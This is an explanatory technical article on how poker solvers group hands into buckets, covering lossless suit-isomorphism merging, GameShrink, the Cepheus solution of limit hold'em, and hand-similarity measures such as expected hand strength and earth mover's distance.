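# Grouping Poker Hands into Buckets: Lossless and Lossy Abstraction in Poker Solvers

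## Information sets, exploitability and why poker solvers shrink the game

A poker solver is a program that computes a strategy for poker, usually one meant to lose as little as possible to an opponent who plays perfectly against it. Full-size poker contains so many different decisions that for most of the field's history no computer could store a separate plan for each one. Researchers therefore had their programs sort similar hands into groups, called buckets, and play every hand in a bucket the same way. This is known as card abstraction, hand abstraction or, more generally, information abstraction. An abstraction is lossless if a perfect strategy for the resulting smaller game is also perfect in the real one. It is lossy if it merges hands whose strategic value differs, which an opponent may be able to exploit. The idea goes back to around 2000, and *Abstraction Agent* (2026) still describes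 it as a core technique for solving large games with hidden information.

### Texas hold'em and Leduc hold'em

Two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em uses an ordinary 52-card deck and has four rounds of betting. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first betting round begins. Three public cards are then dealt face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. On each turn, a player may fold, which surrenders the pot; call, which matches the opponent's bet; or raise. A call when there is nothing to match is known as a check. If neither player has folded by the end, both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones wins the pot. The players swap positions after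 every hand.

In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) describes the usual research version, with blinds of 5 and 10 chips, bets and raises of 10 chips in the first two rounds and 20 in the last two, and at most four bets in a round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum, normally the big blind or the size of the previous bet, up to everything the player has left.

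For many years nobody could check experimental results exactly in either game, so Southey and colleagues also built a smaller one, Leduc hold'em. Much of what researchers know for certain about bucketing comes from this smaller game. Its deck has six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one private card, and a round of betting follows with bets of two chips. One public card then appears, and a second round follows with bets of four chips. Each round allows at most two bets. A player whose private card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

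### Information sets and strategies

A poker player never sees the whole state of the game. Someone who holds two aces before the flop knows those two cards and the betting so far, but the opponent may hold any of the 1,225 pairs that the other fifty cards can form. These 1,225 possible game states make up one information set, which is the set of all states that a player cannot tell apart when deciding. A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at every information set, so the probabilities must be the same in all the states within a set.

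Leduc is small enough that its information sets can be counted by hand. A betting round has six points at which a player must act, and it can end in five ways with both players still in. The first round has 6 × 3 = 18 information sets, one for each decision point and each rank of private card. The second has 5 × 6 × 9 = 270, because each of the five ways to reach it leads to six decision points, each with nine combinations of private and public rank. The total is 288.

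The same multiplication works for limit hold'em, where the betting in one round does not restrict the betting in the next. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives a total of 319,365,922,522,608 information sets, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴. Nearly all of them are on the river, where about 56 billion combinations of private and public cards are multiplied by 5,670 betting histories.

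### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Two-player poker is zero-sum, meaning one player wins exactly what the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could win more on average by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same average result, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least that value against any opponent. The value need not be zero for each seat. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) shows that in limit hold'em the dealer has an advantage of between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand. Since the players alternate as dealer, the advantage cancels over each pair of hands.

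A best response is the strategy that wins the most against a given, known strategy. It need not be a sensible way to play against anyone else. Exploitability is the amount that a best response wins beyond the value of the game, and Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, average it over the two positions:

ε(σ) = [ u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) ] / 2

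Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the program's strategies in the first and second positions, b₂(σ₁) and b₁(σ₂) are the best responses to them, and u₁ and u₂ are the average winnings in each position. The value of the game cancels out of the formula because it is a gain in one position and an equal loss in the other. This is convenient because the value of a large game may be unknown. An equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, which is the lowest possible.

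A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in the small blind and a whole one in the big blind. No opponent can win more than that, so the strategy's exploitability is the average of the two, 0.75 big blinds per hand. A strategy with higher exploitability loses more, against the opponent who best exploits it, than folding every hand does.

Exploitability is a worst-case measure, so it does not reflect how much a strategy wins from opponents who make mistakes. Two strategies with very different exploitability can play each other nearly to a draw. Exploitability still matters for researchers who want a strategy that is safe against an unknown opponent.

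### CFR and the size of the gap

Most of the solvers in this history use counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself over many iterations, starting from an arbitrary strategy. At each information set I it compares what each action a would have earned with what its current strategy earned there. It weights the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player were trying to get there. The accumulated difference is the regret R(I, a). The program treats negative regrets as zero, writes the result R⁺, and on the next iteration plays each action in proportion to it, a rule called regret matching:

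probability of a at I = R⁺(I, a) / Σ_b R⁺(I, b)

With regrets of −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, the program calls three times in four, raises once in four and never folds. If no action has positive regret, it chooses each action with equal probability. The average strategies over all iterations approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game in which the players remember what they have seen and done. A standard implementation stores a regret value and an average-strategy value for each action at each information set, so its memory use grows with the number of information sets times the number of actions.

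Limit hold'em needed far too much memory. Even after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits, which loses nothing, Johanson counts 3.6 × 10¹³ pairs of information set and action. Storing two eight-byte numbers for each pair takes 523 terabytes of working memory. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) reports that the largest game solved with CFR by 2012 had 8.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets. Bowling and colleagues give 3.8 × 10¹⁰ for the same work, Eric Jackson's program Slumbot. Even by the larger figure, the full game was about 3,600 times too big.

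No-limit hold'em is far larger. The version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2010, with stacks of 20,000 dollars and a big blind of 100, has about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets by Johanson's count, and no foreseeable hardware could hold a table of that size. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had solved limit hold'em without any lossy grouping of hands, using 900 core-years of computation and 10.9 terabytes of disk space. Until then, anyone who wanted a strategy for the whole of either game had to shrink it first.

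### Group, solve, play

An abstraction is a many-to-one map from the information sets of the real game to those of a smaller game, called the abstract game. If two information sets map to the same one, the player plays each action with the same probability in both, so both must offer the same legal actions. Grouping only by cards meets this requirement automatically, because the program keeps the full betting history and merges hands only where that history is identical.

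Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, divides the procedure into three steps. First, the designer, or more often an algorithm, groups the information sets into buckets. A solver such as CFR then finds an approximate equilibrium of the abstract game. To play the real game, the program looks up the bucket for its hand and acts with the probabilities stored there. Sandholm distinguishes this grouping, called information abstraction, from action abstraction, which removes some legal moves, for example by allowing only a few bet sizes. No-limit programs have usually needed both kinds of abstraction.

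*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) uses, among others, a simple grouping of cards in Leduc that lets a player know only whether the private card is a king and, later, whether it has paired the public card. The first round then has two buckets per decision point and the second has four, so the 288 information sets shrink to 6 × 2 + 5 × 6 × 4 = 132. The reduction is much larger in hold'em. Zinkevich and colleagues split the private hands into ten buckets of equal size, split each of those into ten on the flop, and did the same on the turn and river, leaving the betting unchanged. Their abstract game had 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets, one for about every five and a half million in the real game, and four processors found a close approximation to its solution in less than two weeks.

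The second step produces an equilibrium between two players who must both play every hand in a bucket the same way. An opponent in the real game can play those hands differently, which is why a nearly perfect solution of the abstract game can be a poor strategy for the real one.

### What one bad merge costs

Suppose the pot holds 1 unit and the opponent bets 1 more. Suppose also that the opponent makes this bet with every possible hand and that no further betting follows, so a hand's equity e is its chance of winning at showdown against a random hand. A call costs 1 and wins 2 if the hand is best. Calling therefore earns 2e − (1 − e) = 3e − 1 on average, while folding earns 0, so a call needs an equity of at least 1/3.

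Now suppose two equally likely hands have equities of 0.30 and 0.50. A player who can tell them apart folds the first and calls with the second, for an average of (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 pot. If the hands share a bucket, the bucket's equity is 0.40 and calling earns 0.2 pot on average, so the player calls with both. Calling with the weaker hand loses 0.1 pot on average, and that hand comes up half the time, so merging the two lowers the player's average profit by 0.05 pot.

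The loss depends on where the threshold between calling and folding falls, and the distance between the hands' equities predicts it poorly. Hands with equities of 0.40 and 0.60 are just as far apart, yet they can share a bucket in this spot without any loss because both should call. Hands with equities of 0.10 and 0.50 average 0.30, so the whole bucket folds. The better hand then gives up a profitable call, and the average loss is 0.25 pot.

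These figures are losses against one fixed opponent, who bets every hand and never adapts. Exploitability instead measures losses against an opponent who makes the best combination of adjustments over the entire game, from both positions. For example, an opponent who knew that both hands call would stop bluffing into them. If that opponent bet only with hands that beat the weaker of the two, the weaker hand's equity facing a bet would drop from 0.30 to zero, and each call with it would lose a whole pot instead of a tenth of one.

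### Units, and figures that do not compare

Papers on hold'em mostly report exploitability in mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind per game, where a game is one hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues mention 50 mbb/g as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent. They call limit hold'em "essentially solved" at a threshold of 1 mbb/g because luck could still outweigh so small an edge over a lifetime of play. Someone who played the best response to such a strategy without error, for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. Their own solution is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g.

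Older papers use millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, the fixed bet in the early rounds. In limit hold'em the small bet equals the big blind, so a millibet is also a thousandth of a big blind. Leduc has no blinds. Waugh and colleagues set the small bet at two chips in limit Leduc and one chip in their no-limit version, so the size of a millibet differs between the two games in their paper.

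A loss given as a fraction of the pot, as in the example above, describes a single decision. Converting it to mbb/g requires the size of the pot and how often the situation occurs. A loss of 0.05 pot in a pot of two big blinds is 100 mbb, which averages 2 mbb/g if the situation occurs once in fifty hands.

Exploitability figures from Leduc and hold'em can't be compared directly, even in the same units, because the games have different decks, pots and numbers of rounds. The rules of Leduc also vary between papers. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses bets of two and then four chips, while *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) describes a version with the same bet, typically two chips, in both rounds. Waugh and colleagues report exploitability for the first player only, not an average over both positions. Zinkevich and colleagues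 report 2.2 millibets per hand for their ten-bucket strategy, but this is what an opponent restricted to the same buckets could win, and an unrestricted opponent could win more.

Exploitability comparisons are reliable when the game, the unit and the range of strategies open to the opponent all stay the same. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) meets these conditions. It tests its grouping methods on three games, one of them an endgame of no-limit hold'em, with 20, 50 and 200 buckets, and compares their exploitability within each game.

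## Merging hands that are exactly equivalent

Hold'em ranks the thirteen card values but not the four suits. Before the flop, A♠K♠ therefore has exactly the same prospects as A♥K♥, and a solver that stores a separate strategy for each does the same work twice. Merging such hands doesn't reduce playing strength, so solvers normally do it before any other grouping.

### Relabelling the suits

Suits can be renamed throughout a deal, for example by swapping spades and hearts on every card the player, the opponent and the board hold. Any such rearrangement of the four suits preserves pairs and flushes, so the same player wins the same pot, and the new deal is exactly as likely as the original. Two hands are therefore equivalent if renaming the suits turns one into the other. The literature calls this suit isomorphism.

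The two ace-kings would differ in value against an opponent who folds every spade and plays every heart. But hold'em has an equilibrium that ignores the names of the suits. To see why, suppose a player secretly draws one of the 24 possible renamings of the suits at random before each hand and applies an equilibrium strategy to the renamed cards. Renaming changes no payoff, so the player's worst-case result stays the same, and the strategy as a whole now treats all suits alike. A solver can therefore restrict its search to such strategies.

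To merge equivalent hands, a program needs one representative of each class, called the canonical hand. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen's 2007 paper *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* describes a rule that assigns suit labels as the cards are dealt. If both private cards share a suit, as in A♣7♣, that suit becomes suit 1 and the other three stay unassigned. If the cards differ in suit and value, as in A♣7♠, the higher card's suit becomes suit 1 and the other card's suit becomes suit 2. With a pair such as 7♠7♥, the two suits are tied for suit 1 until a later card separates them.

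The 1,326 starting hands fall into 169 classes under this rule. Each of the 13 pairs can be dealt in 6 ways. Each of the 78 combinations of two different values has a suited version, which can be dealt in 4 ways, and an unsuited version, which can be dealt in 12. This gives 13 + 78 + 78 = 169 classes and 13 × 6 + 78 × 4 + 78 × 12 = 1,326 hands.

Burnside's lemma, a standard result about symmetry, gives the same total by a route that also works for later rounds. It equates the number of classes with the average number of hands that a renaming leaves unchanged, taken over all 24 renamings. The renaming that does nothing leaves all 1,326 hands unchanged. Each of the 6 renamings that swap two suits preserves 338 hands: 325 whose cards both lie in the other two suits, and 13 pairs made of the two swapped suits. Each of the 3 double swaps preserves 26 pairs, each of the 8 rotations of three suits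 preserves the 78 hands within the fourth suit, and the 6 rotations of all four preserve nothing:

(1,326 + 6 × 338 + 3 × 26 + 8 × 78 + 6 × 0) / 24 = 4,056 / 24 = 169

The first term also limits how much suit symmetry can reduce the count. It always equals the full raw count, and the other terms cannot be negative, so the number of classes is at least a twenty-fourth of the raw count.

### The counts in each round

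From one player's point of view, each of the 1,326 private hands can be followed by 19,600 possible flops, then 47 turn cards and 46 river cards. Multiplying these numbers in order gives the raw counts below. The canonical counts come from Johanson.

| Round | Raw hands | Canonical hands | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 1,326 | 169 | 7.8 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 20.2 |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 22.1 |
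| River | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 23.1 |

*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* has the same canonical counts but mistakenly prints smaller raw figures for the last two rounds, 1,195,521,600 and 5,379,847,200. The first comes from multiplying by 46 turn cards when 47 remain. The second comes from multiplying that figure by 45 river cards when 46 remain, and then dropping a final zero.

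Compression improves from round to round because symmetric hands become rarer. Swapping the two suits in a pair of sevens leaves the hand unchanged, so its class contains fewer than 24 deals. By the river, swapping any two suits usually changes the seven cards, so most classes contain the full 24 deals.

Limit hold'em needed a far larger reduction than the ceiling of 24. Merging by suits leaves 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about 363 times as many as Bowling and colleagues give for the largest game solved with CFR by 2012. Just storing a finished strategy would take 33 terabytes, at one byte for each action at each information set.

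The river count is much smaller if the program discards the order in which the public cards were dealt. Any of the five could have come last, and any of the remaining four just before it, so 20 raw deals merge into one. Gilpin and colleagues use the resulting count of 2,809,475,760 when they sort river hands by their chance of winning. Accounting for suit symmetry with Burnside's lemma reduces it to 123,156,254. On the turn, where only four deals merge into one, the raw count becomes 305,377,800 and the canonical count 13,960,050.

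Ignoring the order in which the public cards were dealt does not change a hand's showdown odds against a random hand, but it generally discards information that a strategy needs. Suppose the public cards include three hearts and the opponent called a bet on the flop. If all three hearts were on the flop, the opponent may have called with a flush. If the third heart came on the river, the opponent may have called with a hand that still needed it. The player's own cards and the betting are the same in both cases, but the opponent's likely hands differ, so the best decision may differ too. The lossless count for the river therefore has to take the order into account, which makes it 2.43 billion.

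### Turning a hand into an index

During play, a program looks up each hand's bucket in a table, using a whole number as the hand's address. Gilpin and colleagues calculated that a table with two bytes for each raw river hand would fill more than 104 gigabytes. With canonical hands, the river table takes less than 5 gigabytes.

Their indexing method starts from a formula for numbering sets. If a set contains the numbers x₁ < x₂ < … < x_k, all between 0 and n − 1, its colexicographical index is

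C(x₁, 1) + C(x₂, 2) + … + C(x_k, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Every set of size k gets a different index, and the indices run from 0 upwards without gaps.

With the private hand 7♠7♥ and the flop 3♦J♦A♥, the ace breaks the tie between the sevens, so hearts become suit 1 and spades suit 2. Diamonds become suit 3 and clubs suit 4. This flop belongs to the case "two cards in one new suit, one card in an old suit". The two new-suit cards can have C(13, 2) = 78 pairs of values, and the old-suit card can have 12 values because the player already holds the seven of that suit. This gives 78 × 12 = 936 canonical flops for each private pair, each representing four real flops.

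If card values are numbered from 0 for a deuce, the three and the jack form the set {1, 9}, whose index is C(1, 1) + C(9, 2) = 37. The ace is number 11 among the twelve remaining cards of its suit, so the combined index is 37 × 12 + 11 = 455. There are thirteen possible private pairs and sevens are number 5, so the position within this case is 455 × 13 + 5 = 5,920. The program then adds an offset to give each case its own block of numbers. The scheme distinguishes 60 cases and shrinks the tables for all four rounds by a factor of 23.1.

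*Poker Hand Isomorphisms* (Waugh, 2013) provides a public C library for merging equivalent hands, which accompanies the workshop paper *A Fast and Optimal Hand Isomorphism Algorithm*. The library converts hands into a tight range of indices and back. It ignores both which suit is which and the order of cards within a betting round, so A♠K♠, K♦A♦ and K♥A♥ all get the same preflop index.

Merging equivalent hands also reduces computing time. To find how often hands in one river bucket beat hands in another, Gilpin and colleagues would have had to enumerate 5.56 × 10¹³ deals, which would have taken more than a month of processor time. Instead, they generated only canonical deals and weighted each by the number of real deals it represents. They also used the fact that swapping the two players' private hands reverses the result. The job ran more than 44 times faster and finished in less than a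 day. The maximum possible speedup is 48 times, because there are 24 ways to rename the suits and the swap doubles that number.

### GameShrink

People notice suit symmetry by looking at how playing cards work. *Lossless Abstraction of Imperfect Information Games*, by Gilpin and Sandholm, introduced GameShrink, an algorithm that searches for equivalences automatically, without any built-in concept of suits.

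It applies to games with ordered signals, which have a fixed number of rounds. In each round, chance reveals some signals, which in poker are cards, either to everyone or to one player. The players then take turns choosing actions that everyone can see. The signals do not affect which actions are legal. If the game reaches a showdown, the payoffs depend on how the signals rank, and better signals never earn a player less after the same betting. Poker fits this description well, unlike games with secret moves or games in which a player's cards limit their legal actions.

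Because the cards and the betting are separate, GameShrink can leave the betting out and work on a tree of signals alone, which is far smaller than the game tree. It tests pairs of nodes for a relation called ordered game isomorphism, starting at the bottom:

1. Two complete sets of signals are equivalent if they give every player the same payoff after every possible sequence of bets.
2. Two earlier nodes are equivalent if some one-to-one pairing of their children matches each child with an equivalent and equally likely one.

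The second step is a standard matching problem, and the algorithm has already compared a node's children by the time it reaches that node. It then merges equivalent nodes that share a parent. Because it merges only siblings, a player never forgets an earlier distinction that the abstract game has kept.

In Leduc hold'em, a player holding the first jack may see the second jack, either queen or either king as the public card. A player holding the second jack may see the same cards, with the first jack in place of the second. Pairing the two jacks with each other, and each queen and king with itself, matches the outcomes exactly, so the two jacks merge. A jack and a queen don't merge, because no pairing of the public cards matches their outcomes. A queen with a king on the table still beats either jack, while an unpaired jack beats nothing, whatever the public card is.

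Gilpin and Sandholm's main theorem is that any equilibrium of the merged game is also an equilibrium of the original. Suppose a player could gain in the original game by playing two merged hands differently, while the opponent follows the merged strategy. Each future of one hand has an equally likely counterpart for the other, with the same payoffs, and the opponent responds to both in the same way. The two hands therefore pose the same decision problem, so the player could play both in whichever of the two ways earns more and do at least as well. But that strategy is also available in the merged game, where no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium.

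The guarantee covers the merges GameShrink makes, but GameShrink may not find every harmless merge. Sandholm notes that algorithms that work through a game level by level can miss even obvious lossless abstractions. He reports that a 2014 method by Kroer and Sandholm finds a lossless abstraction when one is available and bounds the loss when none is small enough.

### Rhode Island hold'em

The main demonstration of GameShrink was on Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game that earlier researchers had proposed as a challenge problem. Each player antes 5 dollars and receives one private card from a full deck. Two public cards follow, one at a time, with a round of limit betting after each deal. The best three-card hand wins. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. The largest poker games that Koller and Pfeffer had solved in 1997 had 140,000 nodes, according to Gilpin and Sandholm (2007)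 in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*.

Both efforts used linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear formula under a list of linear constraints. The linear program for a two-player zero-sum game has roughly one row or column for each sequence of choices a player can make. For Rhode Island hold'em it had 91,224,226 rows and columns, far too many for the solvers of the time. GameShrink found its merges in less than a second, and they reduced the program to 1,237,238 rows and columns. Removing strategies that were never better than some alternative made it slightly smaller. A commercial solver then needed 25 gigabytes of memory and seven days and seventeen hours to find an exact equilibrium.

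The linear program shrank about 74-fold in each dimension, more than relabelling suits alone can explain. A private card and two public cards can be dealt in order in 52 × 51 × 50 = 132,600 ways, and relabelling suits reduces these to 9,997, a factor of only about 13. GameShrink also merges hands that relabelling suits can't turn into each other. Suppose a player holds 5♠ and the first public card is K♥. The second might be Q♠, which shares a suit with the five, or Q♦, which shares a suit with neither card. In both cases the public cards have different suits, so nobody can make a flush, and the opponent's possible hands match one for one, which makes the two queens worth exactly the same.

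### Adding a tolerance

GameShrink can also produce lossy abstractions. The designer sets a threshold for each round, and the algorithm treats two hands as the same if they differ by less than that threshold. GS1, an early Texas hold'em program from Gilpin and Sandholm, used this lossy version and was competitive with the best programs of its time.

In *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques*, Gilpin and Sandholm explain why they moved on from the algorithm. The most serious problem is that if hand A resembles B and B resembles C, the algorithm puts all three together, even if A and C have little in common. With a tolerance of 0.05 in equity, a chain of ten hands spaced 0.04 apart would all land in one bucket, although the weakest and the strongest differ by 0.36. Large groups also tend to attract more hands.

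The other two problems are practical. A designer usually knows how large a linear program the computer can handle, but the thresholds do not directly set the number of buckets, so finding suitable values takes trial and error. Each trial was also slow. Abstracting a version of Texas hold'em cut down to three rounds took over a month. Gilpin and Sandholm switched to clustering, which lets the designer choose the number of buckets in advance.

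None of these complaints applies to the exact form of GameShrink, but the linear programs for Texas hold'em would have been far too large to solve.

### Cepheus: limit hold'em without lossy buckets

In 2013, Johanson thought conventional hardware could not yet solve limit hold'em exactly, but that better hardware conceivably could. Two years later, Bowling and colleagues solved the game with a program called Cepheus, which merges only equivalent hands. Johanson (2016), who worked on Cepheus, describes this as the first solution of any imperfect-information game that people play competitively.

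Faster computers were only part of the explanation. The team also used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration. In ordinary CFR, the program doesn't retry an action that did badly early on until later gains have offset its accumulated losses. CFR+ lets the program return to the action as soon as it proves useful, and in practice the strategies converge much faster.

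The second change was in how the program stored its values. It saved them as scaled whole numbers, in an order chosen to compress well, which shrank the accumulated regrets about thirteenfold. It also kept them on disk, and each machine loaded only the part it was working on. The computation took up 10.9 terabytes, about one forty-eighth of the 523 terabytes Johanson had calculated for a standard solver.

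Even so, the computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or roughly 900 years of work for a single core. That is several thousand times the processor time that Zinkevich and colleagues had needed, on older hardware, for their ten-bucket strategy. The team divided the game into 110,565 pieces, spread them over the cluster, and completed 1,579 passes through the game at about an hour each.

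The resulting strategy is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g because the computation stopped after finitely many passes and rounded its numbers along the way. Grouping hands added nothing to this figure, so a longer and more precise run could reduce it further. With a lossy abstraction, more computing usually can't remove the error caused by grouping, because the strategy must treat all hands in a bucket identically.

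### Why the method stops short of no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em uses the same cards as limit, so the canonical counts are the same. In the version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010, merging equivalent hands lowers the number of information sets from 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰. Johanson calculates that a standard solver would then need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory (one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), which is far too much even with the kind of compression that made Cepheus feasible.

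Almost all of this size comes from the betting. The 2009 competition also gave each player 200 big blinds, but the big blind was 2 dollars instead of 100. Players bet in whole dollars, so the 2009 game had far fewer bet sizes, and it had 6 × 10⁴⁶ information sets after merging. The 2010 game has about 10¹⁵¹ betting sequences that lead to a decision, so even a program that put every hand into a single bucket would have that many decisions to store.

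Some no-limit games are small enough to solve exactly. Johanson proposed one as a testbed, with a 20-card deck, two betting rounds and 20 dollars per player. It has 155 million information sets after suit merging and needs about 7 gigabytes.

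## Measuring how similar two hands are from the cards

To merge hands that are similar but not equivalent, a program needs a number for how far apart two hands are. In the earliest work, experts judged similarity by hand. Sparbot, a limit hold'em program from 2003, had six buckets for different chances of winning and a seventh for hands that an expert thought likely to improve, according to Gilpin and colleagues. Later programs calculated similarity automatically, most of them from the cards alone, without considering how anyone would bet.

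### Hand strength and its average

A player on the river can see seven cards, so the opponent holds one of the C(45, 2) = 990 pairs that the other 45 cards can form. Hand strength (HS) is the chance of beating a random one of these pairs, with a tie worth half a win:

HS = (wins + ties / 2) / 990

Before the river, a program can average this figure over every way of completing the public cards. This average is called expected hand strength, or E[HS], and is the same quantity as the equity in the earlier betting examples. On the turn, it covers 46 possible river cards with 990 comparisons each, or 45,540 in total. Before the flop, it covers more than two million boards. *Online Enhancement of existing Nash Equilibrium Poker Agents* (Lu, 2016) gives the example of A♣K♣, which wins outright about 66.2% of the time and has an E[HS] of 0.6704 once ties are included.

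Some designers manually chose the range of E[HS] values for each bucket. Equal-sized buckets like those of Zinkevich and colleagues are called percentile buckets.

When the betting is over, E[HS] is all a player needs, because it determines the average share of the pot. It is less useful when decisions remain. For example, suppose two hands on the turn both have an E[HS] of 0.5. One is a steady hand that will have a strength of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 on the river, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The other is a draw that will have a strength of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability.

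If the opponent waits for the river card and then bets the size of the pot with every hand, a call earns 3e − 1 pots at equity e. A player with the steady hand folds when its equity is 0.3 and calls otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.525 pot. A player with the draw folds half the time and otherwise calls with an equity of 0.9, for an average of 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85 pot. The draw is worth more because the player learns whether it is good before paying anything.

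### Squared strength and nested buckets

A simple correction is to square each river strength before averaging. This gives expected hand strength squared, E[HS²], which rewards hands whose strength varies:

E[HS²] = (E[HS])² + variance of HS

The steady hand scores 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 and the draw scores 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, so their scores now differ. But a hand whose strength is 0.64 on every river card also scores 0.41. Against a pot-sized all-in bet on the turn, calling earns 0.92 times the pot with that hand and 0.5 times the pot with the draw.

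Using both measures separates all three hands. A nested scheme sorts hands into percentile buckets by E[HS²] and then splits each bucket by E[HS]. Johanson and colleagues describe versions with 5 × 2 = 10 and 150 × 60 = 9,000 buckets. On the river, there are no future cards to average over, so E[HS²] ranks hands in the same order as E[HS] and the second split adds nothing. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, used nested percentile buckets from 2007 to 2009.

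Together the two numbers fix the mean and variance of a hand's future strength. Gilpin and colleagues object that hands with the same mean and variance can still call for different play. For example, one hand might reach 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, while another reaches 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.1 or 0.9 with probability 1/8 each. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Against the same river bet as before, the first is worth 0.55 of the pot and folds half the time, while the second is worth about 0.59 of the pot and folds one time in eight.

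### Comparing whole histograms

Instead of summarising the possible river strengths, a program can keep them all in a histogram, with one bar for each range of strength. It then needs a distance between histograms. Earth mover's distance treats the bars as piles of earth and measures the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If the bars lie along a line, one pass from left to right is enough. Let P and Q be the running totals of the two histograms p and q. Then, in units of one bar,

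EMD(p, q) = Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The difference between the running totals at bar i is the amount of probability that has to cross from that bar to the next. For the steady hand and the draw, the calculation is:

| River strength | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hand | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Draw | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Running total, steady hand | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
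| Running total, draw | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.5 bars. A better steady hand, with the same histogram shifted one bar to the right, is 1 bar from the original steady hand, although its E[HS] is 0.7 instead of 0.5. A program that uses E[HS] would group the steady hand with the draw, while one that uses earth mover's distance would group it with the better steady hand.

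Ordinary straight-line distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each bar. It does not depend on how far apart the bars are. For three hands that are certain to end at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the L2 distance between any two is √2, while the earth mover's distance is one bar between the first and second hands and four bars between the first and third.

### Four starting hands

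Johanson and colleagues illustrate the difference with four hands before the flop. Two are small pairs, 4♠4♥ with an E[HS] of 0.570 and 6♠6♥ with 0.633. The other two are suited high cards that can become straights and flushes, T♠J♠ with 0.575 and Q♠K♠ with 0.634. The small pairs usually end up close to their average strength. The suited hands almost never do, because the public cards usually make them either strong or weak.

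| Hands compared | Difference in E[HS] | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4♠4♥ and 6♠6♥ | 0.063 | 3.101 |
| T♠J♠ and Q♠K♠ | 0.059 | 3.103 |
| 4♠4♥ and T♠J♠ | 0.005 | 6.212 |
| 6♠6♥ and Q♠K♠ | 0.001 | 5.286 |
| 4♠4♥ and Q♠K♠ | 0.064 | 5.143 |
| 6♠6♥ and T♠J♠ | 0.058 | 6.462 |

(The paper prints the last difference in E[HS] as 0.015, but 0.633 − 0.575 is 0.058.)

With two buckets, E[HS] groups the pair of fours with suited jack-ten and the pair of sixes with suited king-queen. Earth mover's distance puts the fours and sixes in one bucket and the two suited hands in the other.

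The distances also show how much of each gap comes from average strength. Earth mover's distance is at least the difference between two histograms' means, and equals it when one histogram is a shifted copy of the other. The published distances are consistent with histogram bars about 0.02 wide. On that scale, the two small pairs differ in E[HS] by about 3.1 bars, which accounts for nearly all of their distance. The fours and jack-ten differ in E[HS] by only a quarter of a bar, so nearly all of their distance of 6.2 comes from the histograms' shapes.

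### Strength against eight groups of opposing hands

On the river, each histogram shrinks to a single spike at the hand's current strength, and earth mover's distance becomes the plain difference in HS. Two river hands can have the same HS while beating quite different opposing hands. To capture this, Johanson and colleagues divided the 169 classes of starting hand into eight clusters and calculated a hand's strength against each cluster separately. They call the result opponent cluster hand strength, or OCHS. The distance between hands x and y is the L2 distance between their two lists of eight numbers:

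d(x, y) = √( Σₖ (OCHSₖ(x) − OCHSₖ(y))² ), with k running from 1 to 8

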